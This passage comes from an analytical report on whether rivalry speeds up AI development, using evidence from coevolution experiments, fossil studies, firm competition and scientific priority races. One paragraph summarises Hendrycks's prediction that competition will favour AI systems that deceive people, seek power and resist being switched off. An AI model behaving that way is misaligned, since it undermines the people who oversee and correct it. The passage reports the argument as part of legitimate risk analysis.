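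By analogy, a company that sells only AI might respond more strongly to a rival than one that could survive on advertising revenue. The analogy is loose because the difference in response in biology comes from which animals actually die, while managers can respond to the fear of a defeat that never happens.

Dawkins and Krebs also describe four ways a race can turn out, none of which is endless acceleration. One side may drive the other extinct. One side may reach the best design available to it, which prevents the other from reaching its own. Both may reach a point from which neither can improve by a small change, as flowers and bees may have done. Or the two sides may cycle for ever. In their conclusion, which *This Week's Citation Classic* (2008) quotes, they add that a runaway race might hasten a lineage's own extinction. *Evolutionary dynamics of predator—prey systems* notes that a predator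 that evolved faster than its prey could destroy the prey and so cause its own extinction.

The article does not claim that most evolution comes from arms races. Mathematical models of predators and prey have not generally supported even the basic idea that an improvement in either one leads to an improvement in the other.

### The Red Queen

In Lewis Carroll's *Through the Looking-Glass*, the Red Queen tells Alice that it takes all the running she can do to stay in the same place. The biologist Leigh Van Valen borrowed the line in 1973 to explain a pattern in extinctions.

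His evidence was a large set of survivorship curves, which fill six and a half pages of his paper according to *The Original Red Queen's Hypothesis* (2010). Each one shows how many members of a group, such as the genera of a family, lasted to a given age, with the number on a logarithmic scale. The curves were roughly straight lines, as they would be if

*N*(*t*) = *N*₀ × e^(−*δt*)

where *N*₀ is the number at the start and *δ* is a constant rate of extinction. Suppose a group starts with 1,000 genera and *δ* is 0.1 per million years. About 500 remain after 7 million years, 250 after 14 million and 125 after 21 million. A genus that has already lasted 21 million years has the same even chance of lasting another 7 million as a new one.

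Van Valen later wrote in *Taxonomic Survivorship Curves* that this held for all or almost all ecologically similar groups with available data, though the rate differed between groups. Other researchers soon questioned how general the law was, but it seems to fit some groups with good fossil records.

The result is puzzling because natural selection should make old lineages better at surviving. Van Valen proposed that a species' surroundings consist largely of other species, which are improving too. One species' gain is a loss to the others, so all must keep changing and none becomes safer. Brockhurst, Chapman and colleagues (2014) similarly write in *Running with the Red Queen* that species must continually evolve to survive, yet on average their fitness stays the same.

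This prediction is about relative standing, and it is compatible with any speed of progress. Suppose two competitors both score 50 on a test. If each gains 5 points a year, neither gets ahead. The same is true if progress accelerates and each gains 5 points in the first year, 10 in the second and 20 in the third, or if their gains shrink equally every year. So when AI developers keep overtaking each other, that shows at most that they are keeping up with each other, not that progress is speeding up.

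A Red Queen race can involve constant change without progress. *The Red Queen and King in finite populations* (Veller, Hayward and colleagues, 2017) describes a simple game between two populations, such as hosts and parasites. Type A hosts resist type C parasites, so type D parasites spread. Type B hosts resist type D, so type B spreads, and then type C returns because it can infect type B. Finally type A returns, and both populations are back where they started.

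Later writers have nevertheless linked the Red Queen to faster evolution. *Should we hail the Red King*, a study of lichen genomes, describes an arms race that "eventually accelerates evolutionary rates". Biologists have looked for this effect in laboratories and fossils. Van Valen's extinction data cannot show whether it occurs, because a constant risk of extinction doesn't show how fast the survivors were changing.

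### How writers apply evolution to AI

Hendrycks (2023), who directs the Center for AI Safety, argues in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* that natural selection does not need genes. Hendrycks uses three conditions from the biologist Richard Lewontin: individuals must vary, later ones must resemble earlier ones, and some variants must spread more than others. Web browsers meet all three. Chrome spread because people liked features such as tabs, and Internet Explorer lost its users. Microsoft then built its new browser, Edge, on the same technology as Chrome.

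Hendrycks's conclusion is mostly about what AI systems will be like, not how fast they will improve. He expects competition to favour systems that deceive people, seek power and resist being switched off. He calls such systems selfish, meaning that they spread at others' expense, whether or not they intend to. On speed, he suggests that AI systems able to modify themselves could one day pass through several generations in a few minutes.

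*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* repeats this argument and extends it to AI companies, saying that evolutionary pressure compels them to move "ever more hastily". One of its examples is OpenAI, which began as a nonprofit and adopted a capped-profit structure in 2019 to raise the money it needed to keep up with better-funded rivals. This is good evidence that OpenAI responded to competitors, but it doesn't show how much later its models would have arrived without that competition.

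In his 2001 essay *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, the inventor Ray Kurzweil makes the stronger claim that biological evolution and technology both accelerate, because each stage of evolution produces tools that speed up the next. If he is right, progress would accelerate even without rivals, like Alder's software after Birch went bankrupt. His evidence includes charts in which milestones, from the first cells to the computer, come closer and closer together. But people remember recent events in more detail than distant ones, so a historian in 1900 could have drawn a similar chart that ended with the railway, the telegraph and the telephone.

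The same difficulty affects *Punctuated Equilibria in Artificial Intelligence*, in which Baciak, Cellucci and Falkowski (2026) apply to AI the idea that species change little for long periods and then change in bursts. They divide the history of AI since 1943 into five eras, and the current era into four epochs. They say the gaps between transitions have shrunk from decades to about a year, and treat this as the defining sign of punctuated equilibrium in AI.

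By their own dates, the completed eras lasted 13, 30, 26 and 5 years, and the current one, which began in 2017, is already longer than the last. The completed epochs, which are subdivisions of an era, lasted about 36, 29 and 22 months, and the current one, which began in September 2024, has lasted 27 months so far. The epochs got shorter for a time, but most of the drop from decades to years comes from comparing eras with epochs. They make a similar switch in their history of the methods that developers use to make models follow instructions, where they compare the 18 and 12 months for which two methods dominated with the weeks between variants of a third, which had itself been dominant since 2024.

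### Matching the terms

Hendrycks treats AI systems as the things that evolve, while Baciak and colleagues call the laboratories the "organisms". The analogy with biological evolution fits AI systems more closely than it fits laboratories.

| | Animals | AI systems | AI companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| What varies | Genes and the traits they affect | Goals, knowledge and planning ability | Openness, speciality and home market |
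| What passes to the next generation | Genes | Designs, training data and sometimes the earlier system itself | Nothing comparable, since companies rarely have offspring |
| What selects | Survival and mating | Users who adopt a system and developers who copy it | Customers and investors |
| What counts as a generation | The time from birth to reproduction | The time from one version to the next | Unclear |

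Companies come closest to reproducing when employees leave to start a new one, as former OpenAI researchers did when they founded Anthropic. Unlike an individual animal, a company can also remake itself by replacing its products, staff and strategy.

If we treat AI systems as the organisms in this analogy, shorter generations speed up their evolution only if the improvement per generation doesn't shrink proportionally. A developer that releases one system a year with a gain of 12 points makes the same progress as one that releases four with gains of 3 points each.

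The fit is also weaker than the table suggests, because selection probably causes only a small part of the improvement in AI. Hendrycks cites the Price equation, a general formula for how the average of a trait changes, as proof that evolution need not involve biology. It can be written as

Δ*Z* = Cov(*w*, *z*)/*W* + E(*w* × Δ*z*)/*W*

where *z* is the trait of each variant, *w* is how much that variant spreads, *Z* and *W* are their averages, and Δ*z* is the difference between a variant and its successor. The first term on the right is the effect of selection. The second is the effect of changes that arise between one generation and the next.

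Suppose two AI models, with capabilities of 100 and 90, share a market equally, so the average capability is 95. Customers then move towards the better model until it has 60% of the market, which raises the average to 96. Each company also releases a successor that is 20 points better, which raises the average to 116. Selection by customers has contributed 1 point of the increase and engineering 20. Engineers try to make each version better than the last, whereas mutations in animals are not aimed at improvement, so changes between parents and offspring usually contribute little to adaptation.

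Rivalry may be why the engineers managed 20 points instead of 15, but the size of that rivalry effect can't be calculated from the equation.

Baciak and colleagues score a model's fitness by its capability, trustworthiness, low cost and compliance with national requirements. They define capability relative to the current frontier, so a model that stays the same loses fitness as others improve, which is a Red Queen effect. But their formula for the best model size doesn't include rivals, so their mathematics doesn't measure an arms race between AI developers.

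That formula does suggest that competitors could diverge, as Dawkins and Krebs expected of different species. In one illustration, the best model size is about 140 billion parameters (the model's adjustable numbers) for a Silicon Valley start-up, 45 billion for a regulated European institution and 23 billion for a developing country with little money. Companies that serve such different customers have less need to match one another, so divergence should slow a race. Baciak and colleagues point out that some developers already specialise in images, in open models or in particular countries. OpenAI and Anthropic look more like the stags, judging by the matching prices they set in September.

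### Where companies differ from species

Evolution has no foresight, so rabbits can't evolve longer legs to prepare for faster foxes in the distant future. A company, however, can start training a model to compete with one it expects from a rival next spring. Responding in advance removes a delay, which should make a race faster. But foresight can also slow a race, because managers may give up if they see that they are hopelessly far behind (the discouragement effect) or hold back if they see a shared danger, as the firms sometimes do in Fudenberg and Koh's models.

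Companies can also copy each other directly. Baciak and colleagues describe how, in January 2025, the Chinese developer DeepSeek released R1, a model that matched OpenAI's o1 on several benchmarks, under a licence that let anyone reuse it. Copying helps companies that are behind, but it doesn't advance the frontier. If a leader scores 100 and a follower scores 80, perfect copying immediately raises the average from 90 to 100, but the top score stays at 100 until somebody finds something new.

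Copying speeds up progress at the frontier when companies have made different discoveries. If a better model needs two new methods and each takes a laboratory a year to find, two laboratories that each find one method and copy the other's need one year instead of two. But copying also makes companies more alike. Hendrycks cites a theorem by the biologist Ronald Fisher that the rate of adaptation is proportional to the amount of variation, so a population with half the variation adapts half as fast. Copying also makes a lead less valuable. In Gan's model, laboratories that published everything immediately had no reason to race.

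Rival developers compete for the same money, chips and skilled people. In the short run this limits how much rivalry can speed up the industry, because chips bought by one company are unavailable to the others. Over several years, suppliers may respond to high prices by building more factories, which would allow the whole industry to go faster. Shortages may also lead to better methods. Baciak and colleagues argue that American limits on chip exports pushed Chinese developers to find more efficient ways to train models. Staff who change employers take their knowledge with them, which has much the same effects as copying.

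Finally, companies can agree to stop or slow down. Hendrycks accepts that enough global coordination could prevent the competition on which natural selection depends. Bees and flowers may have reached a balance that needs no enforcement, because neither side can gain by a small change. But a company that breaks an agreement to slow down may gain a great deal, so the others need a way to detect violations.

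### When the slower side gains

An agreement also raises the question of who gets the better terms. Bergstrom and Lachmann (2003), in *The Red King Effect*, studied mutualisms, which are relationships that benefit both species. They found that the species that evolves more slowly is likely to get a disproportionate share of the benefits.

The University of Washington's *In mutually beneficial relationship slowest evolving species gains upper hand* (2002) uses the example of ants that protect caterpillars from parasites in return for food. The amount of food the caterpillars give is not settled, and a species that evolves quickly gives in to pressure sooner.

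Veller and colleagues set out the model behind this result. In each species, some individuals insist on the arrangement that suits them and others concede. If one partner insists and the other concedes, they get 2 and 1. If both insist, they get nothing. If both concede, each gets *k*. Insisting pays better than conceding as long as the share of the other species that insists is below

(2 − *k*)/(3 − *k*)

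Suppose *k* is 1.5, which puts the threshold at one third, and half of each species insists at first. Members of both species then do better by conceding, so insisting becomes rarer in both. If one species evolves twice as fast, the share of it that insists falls to one third while about 45% of the slower species still insists. From then on, members of the slower species do better by insisting, and the slower species ends up with the payoff of 2.

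If *k* is 0.5, the threshold is 60% and the result reverses. Insisting now spreads in both species, the faster one passes 60% first, and the slower one has to concede. Veller and colleagues also added random mutations and limited population sizes. When *k* was small and mutations were rare, the slower species did better in the long run, but only if it was slow because its population was smaller or selection on it was weaker. Longer generations made no difference. In contests where one side's gain is the other's loss, evolving faster was an advantage.

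AI developers are mostly, but not entirely, in contests of that sort. Suppose two developers would both benefit from a common limit on the size of their models but disagree about where to set it. A company that can't easily change its plans, perhaps because it has already paid for its data centres, might get the limit it prefers. That would affect how the companies share the benefits of the agreement, and the limit might be high or low. Bergstrom did not expect natural selection to favour slow evolution.

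The effect also reverses easily. In *The shift between the Red Queen and the Red King effects in mutualisms*, Gao, Li and Wang (2015) found that rewards for cooperation, unequal payoffs or unequal numbers of partners can shift the advantage from the slower species to the faster one, or back again. In the Wolfram Demonstrations Project's *Mutualism and Evolutionary Multiplayer Games*, the slower species has the advantage when individuals interact in pairs, but the faster one has it when they interact in groups of five. An agreement among all the frontier developers would involve more than two parties, so being slow might not help any of them.

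## Whether coevolving organisms evolve faster

In a laboratory, biologists can stop one competitor from evolving and measure how fast the other evolves. Nobody can run that experiment on AI developers such as OpenAI or Anthropic, so the laboratory experiments are the cleanest available test of whether a rival's response speeds up change. They are much weaker evidence that change keeps getting faster.

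### A virus with and without an evolving opponent

Paterson, Vogwill and colleagues (2010), in *Antagonistic coevolution accelerates molecular evolution*, studied the bacterium *Pseudomonas fluorescens* and a phage (a virus that infects bacteria). They put identical bacteria and identical viruses into twelve tubes of broth. Every 48 hours they moved a sample from each tube into fresh broth, twelve times in all.

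In six of the tubes, the team moved 1% of the contents at each transfer, so both the bacteria and the virus could evolve. In the other six, they killed the bacteria at each transfer and gave the surviving viruses a new batch of the original bacterial strain, so only the viruses could adapt. At the end, the team sequenced the viruses' genomes.

| | Bacteria could evolve | Bacteria stayed the same |
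|---|---|---|
| Genetic distance from the original virus | 22.7 | 11.1 |
| Mutated sites in the genome | 52.8 | 37.5 |
| Genetic distance in the tail-fibre gene alone | 10.9 | 4.5 |
| Share of genetic variation that lay between tubes | 45% | 6% |
| Viruses per millilitre | 25 million | 32 million |

Genetic distance accounts for both the number of mutations and how common each one is. By this measure, the virus changed twice as much when the bacteria could evolve too. Most of the extra change was in four genes that probably help the virus attach to bacteria. If the viruses had reproduced faster or copied their DNA less accurately, mutations would have built up across the whole genome. The coevolving tubes also did not contain more viruses.

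So the rivalry effect is 11.6 of the 22.7 units, or about half of the virus's speed. This is the effect of the bacteria's evolution rather than their presence, because the virus can't reproduce without bacteria to infect.

Other viruses show a similar effect. In *Ongoing Phenotypic and Genomic Changes in Experimental Coevolution* (2011), mutations became established in a phage called Qβ about three times as fast when its host could evolve. *Genomic and phenotypic signatures of bacteriophage coevolution with the phytopathogen Pseudomonas syringae* reports more mutations in coevolved phages than in phages kept on an unchanging host.

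But organisms may also evolve faster when they coevolve with a cooperative partner. *Synergistic coevolution accelerates genome evolution* describes strains of the gut bacterium *E. coli* that had to exchange amino acids to grow. Pairs of these strains evolved faster than bacteria growing independently.

In the title of the 2010 paper, "accelerates" means that coevolving viruses changed faster than the others, not that they kept speeding up. The team sequenced the viruses only once, at the end, so the data give only an average speed over the whole experiment. A virus would have finished at about 22.7 units if it had gained 1.9 units at every transfer, 2.8 at each of the first six and 1 at each of the last six, or the reverse.

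There is also reason to expect a gap between the two groups even if coevolving viruses never speed up. According to *What Can Phages Tell Us about Host-Pathogen Coevolution?*, evolution in a static environment tends to slow down as organisms get close to the best available design. When the host keeps changing, the best design changes too. Perhaps the evolving bacteria mainly kept the viruses from slowing down.

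### More change without more progress

Mutations are also a poor measure of improvement. Hunter, Lyall and colleagues (2026), in *Osmotic conditions shape fitness gains and resistance mechanisms*, grew *E. coli* and the phage T4 separately and together for 36 days, in media with three different concentrations of dissolved substances. The phage improved reliably when it evolved on unchanging bacteria, and in the most concentrated medium it eventually reached about 50 times the density of its ancestor.

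Phages that coevolved with the bacteria generally reached lower densities than their ancestor, and four of the nine populations died out. The comparison is a little unfair to the phages, because Hunter and colleagues tested them on the original bacteria rather than the ones they had evolved to infect. But the bacteria's growth also improved less when they coevolved with phages. Bacteria that evolved alone in the most concentrated medium grew 74% faster there than their ancestors, while the gains of coevolved bacteria were smaller and less consistent, and some grew more slowly than before. The coevolved bacteria had evolved resistance to the phage, but they had none of the mutations in three genes that probably helped the others grow.

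In the tubes with less concentrated media, the bacteria became so resistant that the original virus could not detectably infect them. Many older experiments ended the same way. *Bacteria–phage coevolution as a driver of ecological and evolutionary processes* (2014) reports that early laboratory races usually lasted half to one and a half cycles, where a cycle is one new defence followed by one new attack. Then a bacterium appeared that the virus could not evolve to infect.

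### Why races slow down

The bacterium and phage in the 2010 experiment can keep an arms race going for much longer, but Hall, Scanlan and colleagues (2011) found that it slows over time (*Host-parasite coevolutionary arms races give way to fluctuating selection*).

In this field, an arms race means that bacteria resist more and more kinds of virus while viruses infect more and more kinds of bacteria. Under fluctuating selection, a type of bacterium or virus that does well becomes common, its enemies adapt to it, and it becomes rare again. Evolution can still be rapid, but it has no steady direction.

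Researchers distinguish arms races from fluctuating selection by freezing samples and later testing organisms from different dates against each other. In an arms race, viruses from the tenth transfer easily infect bacteria from the fourth, while viruses from the fourth usually fail against bacteria from the tenth. Under fluctuating selection, the pattern is different. On the leaves of horse chestnut trees, viruses were best at infecting bacteria from the recent past and worse at infecting those from four months earlier, according to *Understanding the ecology and evolution of host–parasite interactions across scales* (2015).

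Hall and his colleagues attribute the slowdown to the growing disadvantage of being a generalist. Suppose that resisting one more kind of virus saves a bacterium 5% of its offspring, but also slows its growth, which reduces its offspring by 1% for the first kind of virus, 2% for the second, and so on. The net gain is then 4% for the first resistance, 3% for the second, 2% for the third, 1% for the fourth and nothing for the fifth. Selection for more resistance weakens at every step, so the race slows before it stops. Richardson's fatigue term has a similar effect in his arms-race equations.

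The race may also reverse. Once most viruses can infect resistant bacteria, resistance gives too little protection to make up for slowing the bacteria's growth, so bacteria that have lost it grow faster. The ability to infect resistant bacteria then no longer benefits viruses, so they lose it too. Resistance becomes useful again, and the cycle restarts.

If a race slows because resistance burdens the organism, it should continue longer when that burden is lighter. Lopez Pascua, Hall and colleagues (2014), in *Higher resources decrease fluctuating selection during host–parasite coevolution*, tested this by coevolving the same bacterium and phage in rich and poor media. They tested 14,400 pairings of individual bacteria and viruses from each of twelve populations. Five of the six populations in rich medium showed an arms race, but only two of the six in poor medium did. More food lightens the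 burden of resistance, and it also supports denser populations, in which bacteria meet viruses more often and need more protection.

The mathematical model in the same paper suggests that escalation has a limit even when the drawbacks of resistance are small enough for both sides to keep widening their range. They eventually reach the maximum and stay there. *Coevolutionary theory of hosts and parasites* (2022) gives physiological limits as another reason why escalation may not be able to continue forever.

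Other conditions affect which pattern appears. *Population mixing promotes arms race host–parasite coevolution* (Gómez, Ashby and Buckling, 2015) found that mixing populations living in soil turned fluctuating selection into an arms race. More kinds of enemy can have the same effect. *High parasite diversity accelerates host adaptation and diversification* (Betts, Gray and colleagues) found that bacteria evolved faster when they faced a more diverse set of viruses, although the viruses became less infective. *Rapidly fluctuating environments constrain coevolutionary arms races by impeding selective sweeps* (Harrison, Laine and colleagues, 2013) found that rapid changes in the food supply limit an arms race, because a useful mutation needs time to spread.

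AI developers have had plenty of money and chips, their closest equivalent to a rich medium. By analogy, a shortage of either might end their race sooner than a truce would. This is only a suggestion, since nobody has measured the equivalent of resistance costs in AI.

### Newts and snakes

Evolution is harder to measure outside the laboratory because nobody can hold the opposing species constant. One of the best-studied cases is on the west coast of North America, where newts of the genus *Taricha* carry tetrodotoxin, a nerve poison, in their skin. Some newts have enough to kill 10 to 20 people. The common garter snake can eat them because of changes in the proteins that the poison attacks.

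Hanifin, Brodie and Brodie (2008), in *Phenotypic Mismatches Reveal Escape from Arms-Race Coevolution*, compared newts and snakes at 28 places from British Columbia to southern California. They measured the poison in the newts and used earlier tests of how much poison it took to slow the snakes. They called a place mismatched if the local snakes could eat any local newt and still crawl at more than 85% of their normal speed, or if eating any local newt would slow them to less than 15%.

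Snakes and newts were mismatched at ten of the 28 sites, with the snakes ahead at all ten. At four of these, the newts were moderately or highly poisonous, but the snakes were among the most resistant known. These snakes seem to have escaped the arms race. At one site, their extreme resistance comes from a change to a single amino acid, so they may have pulled ahead in a single step. Once every snake can eat every newt, a slightly more poisonous newt is no safer than its neighbours, so the snakes no longer put pressure on the newts to become more poisonous.

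In the other six places, the newts had almost no poison and the snakes were about as resistant as their distant ancestors. Hanifin and colleagues think the race probably never started there, although it could have started and then died away.

The predators' lead is surprising because the life–dinner principle predicts that prey, which risk their lives, will evolve faster than predators, which risk only a meal. But a snake that eats a newt too toxic for it may also lose its life.

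Even where newts and snakes are well matched, they may not be responding to each other equally. *The geographic mosaic of arms race coevolution* (Hague, Stokes and colleagues, 2020) examined nine sites in Washington and Oregon, all of them matched. The newts' poison explained about half of the variation in the snakes' resistance. But how closely the newt populations were related explained about 82% of the variation in their poison, more than any other predictor, and the snakes' resistance explained nothing beyond that. The researchers still think that an arms race produced the extreme poison and resistance in central Oregon. Elsewhere, the snakes seem to have evolved in response to the newts, while the newts' poison seems to have depended mostly on their relatedness to neighbouring populations.

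Similarly, if two AI companies have equally good models, one could be following the other, or both could be following a common trend. We also can't learn much from the newts and snakes about how fast they evolved, because both studies compare different places rather than the same place at different times.

### Escalation and the Court Jester

In his 1987 book *Evolution and Escalation*, the palaeontologist Geerat Vermeij used fossils to argue that enemies are a major cause of long-term trends in evolution. His most famous example begins around 200 million years ago, when crabs, fish and other animals that could break shells became more common in the sea. Snails with loosely coiled shells declined, and snails with thick shells, narrow openings and spines took their place. Vermeij thought that snails adapted to crabs, but that crabs adapted mostly to their own predators and competitors.

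Other palaeontologists give more weight to changes in climate, sea level and geology. In 1999 Anthony Barnosky named this view the Court Jester, as a counterpart to the Red Queen. Under this view, most change should come in bursts after a disturbance, whereas evolution driven by rivals should continue even when species' physical surroundings are stable.

The fossil evidence for escalation is mixed. In 2006 Joshua Madin and colleagues examined a global database of seabed invertebrates. Carnivores had become more common over time, and so had prey that burrowed or moved around, as Vermeij would expect. But the associations between these trends were either statistically insignificant or could be explained by differences in how well fossils survive. Michael Benton suggested in 2009 that rivals matter most over short periods and small areas, while climate and geology matter most over millions of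 years and whole continents.

The two views are also compatible. Vermeij himself argued in 1995 that undersea volcanoes set off periods of escalation by warming the climate and releasing nutrients. This fits the finding that bacteria and viruses have arms races in nutrient-rich media.

Evolution sometimes speeds up because a competitor disappears. Felisa Smith and colleagues showed in 2010 that the maximum size of land mammals increased almost exponentially after the dinosaurs died out 66 million years ago. The rate of growth was high but did not rise, and the growth stopped about 40 million years ago.

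### Programs that fight each other

Researchers can follow a race round by round in computer experiments. *Digital Red Queen* (Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues, 2026) used Core War, a 1984 game in which small programs called warriors share a simulated computer's memory and try to crash one another. OpenAI's language model GPT-4.1 mini wrote and revised the warriors. In each round, the system tried many revisions and kept the warrior that did best against all the earlier winners. The team ran this process 96 times, starting from a different warrior each time.

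Over the rounds, the warriors got better at fighting a wide range of opponents. Warriors that had evolved against only one opponent beat or tied an average of 28% of human-written warriors, while one of the best from the longer races beat or tied 85%.

But the warriors' behaviour changed less with each round, partly because of the design. The second opponent doubles the number of enemies a new warrior must face, while the tenth adds only one to the previous nine. Kumar and colleagues were more surprised that warriors from separate runs came to behave more alike, even though their code remained just as varied. This convergence was weak. On the fitted curve, behaviour became more uniform by roughly the same small amount each time the number of rounds doubled.

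Testing new warriors against older winners also reduced the number of cycles, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. There were many such cycles when each new warrior had to beat only the latest winner, and 77% fewer when it had to face as many as ten earlier winners. AI companies compete mainly with their rivals' current models, but their engineers rarely forget how to do what last year's model did, so it isn't obvious which version of the game their competition resembles more.

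### What acceleration would require

The virus experiments support the claim that a rival can increase the rate of change, in some cases doubling or tripling it. The races that researchers followed over time, in bacteria and in Core War, slowed down. Neither case rules out acceleration in AI, because in neither did the source of the improvements get better during the race. GPT-4.1 mini, which wrote the Core War warriors, was no better at writing them in the last round than in the first.

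Competition can sometimes speed up mutation, the source of evolutionary change. In 2007 Csaba Pál and colleagues reported that a quarter of their *P. fluorescens* populations evolved mutation rates 10 to 100 times higher than normal while coevolving with a phage, while none of the populations without the phage did. Evolving a higher mutation rate is the closest biological parallel to a developer using its models to build better ones.

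A higher mutation rate still increases speed only once, as a jump in *k* does in Richardson's equations. For evolution to keep accelerating, the mutation rate would have to keep rising, but most mutations that affect an organism are harmful, so a bacterium that mutates too often damages itself. AI developers may not face a similar limit, since engineers can test a change and discard it if it makes the model worse. Only measurements of AI can establish whether each generation of models speeds up work on the next by a growing amount.

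## Races among firms, scientists and experimental players

Companies and scientists resemble AI developers more than viruses and newts do, because they can anticipate rivals and choose how to respond. Researchers have studied how banks, manufacturers and biologists behave under competition, and have set up artificial races among volunteers. Most of these studies test whether competitors respond to one another or work faster because of their rivals, but hardly any test whether the pace keeps rising.

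### Banks that survived their rivals

In 1996 William Barnett and Morten Hansen applied the Red Queen idea to business. In their theory, a company that loses customers to a rival looks for ways to improve. When it finds one, the rival loses customers and has to improve in turn. Companies that have been through a lot of competition should therefore be stronger competitors.

Barnett and Hansen tested this on banks in Illinois. State law largely prevented banks from opening branches for most of the twentieth century, so a bank's rivals were mostly the other banks nearby. They estimated how a bank's risk of failure depended on the competition it had experienced. For example, two banks may each have three rivals today, but one may have competed with them for ten years while the other has only just begun.

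Recent experience of competition made a bank less likely to fail, as the theory predicts. Experience from the distant past had the opposite effect, perhaps because the bank had learned lessons that no longer applied. Having faced many rivals of different ages also made a bank more likely to fail, since a change that helps against one rival may not help against another.

Barnett and Olav Sorenson later studied the thousands of retail banks that operated in Illinois between 1900 and 1993. Competition led some banks to grow quickly and put more pressure on their rivals. It also made entering the market harder for new banks, so a race of this kind can reduce the number of competitors.

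A lower risk of failure is only indirect evidence of faster improvement. A bank that has faced rivals for ten years has also survived for ten years, and it may have been well run from the start. Survival also depends on how a bank compares with its neighbours, and, as with Van Valen's species, this can be true at any speed of progress.

### How quickly companies answer each other

Derfus, Maggitti and colleagues (2008), in *The Red Queen effect*, studied individual competitive moves in 11 American industries where public companies with a single line of business made at least 70% of the sales. They searched almost 77,000 articles from newspapers, journals and trade magazines and found over 4,700 moves, including price changes, new capacity, expansion into new places, marketing campaigns and product launches. For each move, they counted the days until a rival reacted, according to *Research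 by Curt Grimm and Ken Smith*, an account by the Smith School, the business school where two of the researchers worked.

A company's moves improved its performance, but they also led its rivals to make more moves, and sooner, which took away some of the gain. This is fairly direct evidence that companies respond to each other, and that they respond faster when a competitor is more active.

Evidence from firms' competitive moves is weaker when the question is about innovation, because price cuts and advertising campaigns count as moves just as new products do. The dates of moves can also mislead, as with the cluster of AI releases in September 2026. Two shoe companies that launch running shoes a week apart may both have planned for the spring season a year earlier, rather than one reacting to the other.

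Industry conditions mattered too. Grimm and Smith advise managers to be more cautious about making moves in industries that are growing slowly or dominated by a few companies, because companies there depend more on what their rivals do. By their advice, the small number of leading companies in frontier AI is a reason for more caution, while the industry's fast growth is a reason for less.

Grimm and Smith also argue that this kind of competition makes whole industries fitter. Their example is American airlines after deregulation, when Southwest put so much pressure on its competitors that most airlines now look more like it. The example shows an industry catching up with its most efficient member, but it doesn't show that Southwest improved faster because others were copying it.

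### Profit margins and patents

The theory behind the inverted U is that competition encourages evenly matched firms to innovate and discourages those that lag behind. The data come from *Competition and Innovation*, in which Aghion, Bloom and colleagues (2005) followed 311 companies listed on the London Stock Exchange, in 17 industries, from 1973 to 1994. They measured innovation by the average number of patents per company, giving more weight to patents that later patents cited often. They measured competition by profit margins, since strong competition pushes prices down towards costs. The margin was operating profit minus an estimated cost of capital, divided by sales.

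If *c* is 1 minus the average margin in an industry, so that 1 means perfect competition, their preferred estimate is

expected patents = e^(387.46*c* − 204.55*c*²) × an industry effect × a year effect

The industry effect accounts for some industries always patenting more than others. The curve peaks at *c* = 387.46 / (2 × 204.55) ≈ 0.947, or a margin of 5.3%. The formula implies the following effect sizes.

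| Average profit margin | Patents, compared with the peak |
|---|---|
| 10% | 64% |
| 7% | 94% |
| 5.3% | 100% |
| 3% | 90% |
| 1% | 69% |

If an industry's margin fell from 10% to 7%, it would produce almost 50% more patents. A fall from 3% to 1% would cut patents by about a quarter. The typical industry in the data was already close to the peak of the curve, where small changes in competition hardly affect the number of patents.

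Innovation can also affect competition, for instance when a company's patents keep rivals out and so raise its margin. To deal with this, Aghion and colleagues used changes in government policy that altered competition for reasons largely unrelated to innovation: the privatisations of the Thatcher era, the European Single Market programme of 1988 and interventions by Britain's competition authority. These changes affected different industries at different times. For example, the authority acted on brewing in 1986 and on razor blades in 1990. The resulting curve was almost the same, peaking at a margin of about 6%.

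The inverted U is less certain in other data. When Aghion and colleagues used research spending instead of patents, they found an inverted U again, but the sample was much smaller and the result was not statistically significant. Berghäll (2016) tested the model on Finnish makers of information and communications technology from 1990 to 2003, an industry closer to AI than brewing is. Her results depended on how she measured innovation and overall did not support the model. The idea has still been influential in later empirical work, as Griffith and Van Reenen describe in *Product Market Competition, Creative Destruction and Innovation*.

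AI developers would be hard to place on this curve. A company that invests so heavily that it spends more than it earns has a negative margin, so its *c* would be above 1, which would imply more competition than perfect competition. Even with a perfect measurement, the curve would only give the number of innovations per year at a given level of competition. Innovation would keep accelerating only as long as competition kept moving towards the curve's peak.

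### Biologists racing to publish

The best evidence on how racing affects speed comes from structural biology. Biologists in this field work out a protein's three-dimensional shape by growing a crystal of it, firing X-rays at the crystal and fitting a model to the resulting pattern. Several teams may be working on the same protein without knowing it, and the first to publish gets most of the credit. Hill and Stein (2025), in *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science*, found that teams that lose such a race are less likely to publish in a top journal and get 21% fewer citations, so they lose some of the credit but not all of it.

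In a companion paper, *Race to the Bottom* (2025), Hill and Stein asked how this competition affects the work. They used the Protein Data Bank, a public archive to which scientists worldwide submit their structures. It records when a team collected its X-ray data and when it submitted the finished structure, along with objective measures of quality. One is resolution, the finest detail the X-ray data can distinguish, measured in ångströms (ten-billionths of a metre). Below 1.5 ångströms the structure has almost no errors, while above 4 the positions of individual atoms are meaningless.

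Hill and Stein examined 20,434 structures, each the first of its protein. They estimated each project's potential, meaning how important it looked before scientists started, by predicting its citations from facts known at the time, such as which organism the protein came from and how many papers already discussed it. Then they compared projects at the 90th percentile of potential with projects at the 10th.

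In university and company laboratories, high-potential projects had about a 10% chance of ending in a race between two teams, compared with 6% for low-potential projects. A typical low-potential project took 1.8 years from X-ray data to submission, and teams finished high-potential projects about two and a half months sooner. The structures from high-potential projects were 0.7 standard deviations lower in quality.

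### Is it competition or importance?

These differences alone don't show that competition made anybody rush. Important proteins might be harder to solve well, or careless scientists might be drawn to fashionable topics.

Hill and Stein checked the second possibility by comparing projects led by the same scientist. Quality was still lower on the high-potential ones, although the difference in time was no longer statistically significant. They also adjusted for protein size, since large proteins are harder to solve. Size strongly predicted quality, but adjusting for it reduced the quality gap between high- and low-potential projects by only about a tenth.

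Size doesn't capture everything that makes a protein difficult to solve, so Hill and Stein also used a group of scientists who had less reason to race. Structural-genomics centres are publicly funded and aim to solve a wide variety of proteins and release the results. They published papers on only 19% of their structures, compared with 83% for other laboratories. If important proteins are harder in some hidden way, they should be harder for these centres too. The difference between the two groups should then show the effect of competition. The table gives this difference, based on Hill and Stein's estimates.

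| | Time taken on high-potential projects, compared with low-potential ones | Quality of high-potential projects, compared with low-potential ones |
|---|---|---|
| University and company laboratories | 2.5 months shorter | 0.65 standard deviations lower |
| Structural-genomics centres | 1.8 months longer | 0.26 standard deviations lower |
| Difference | 4.3 months shorter | 0.39 standard deviations lower |

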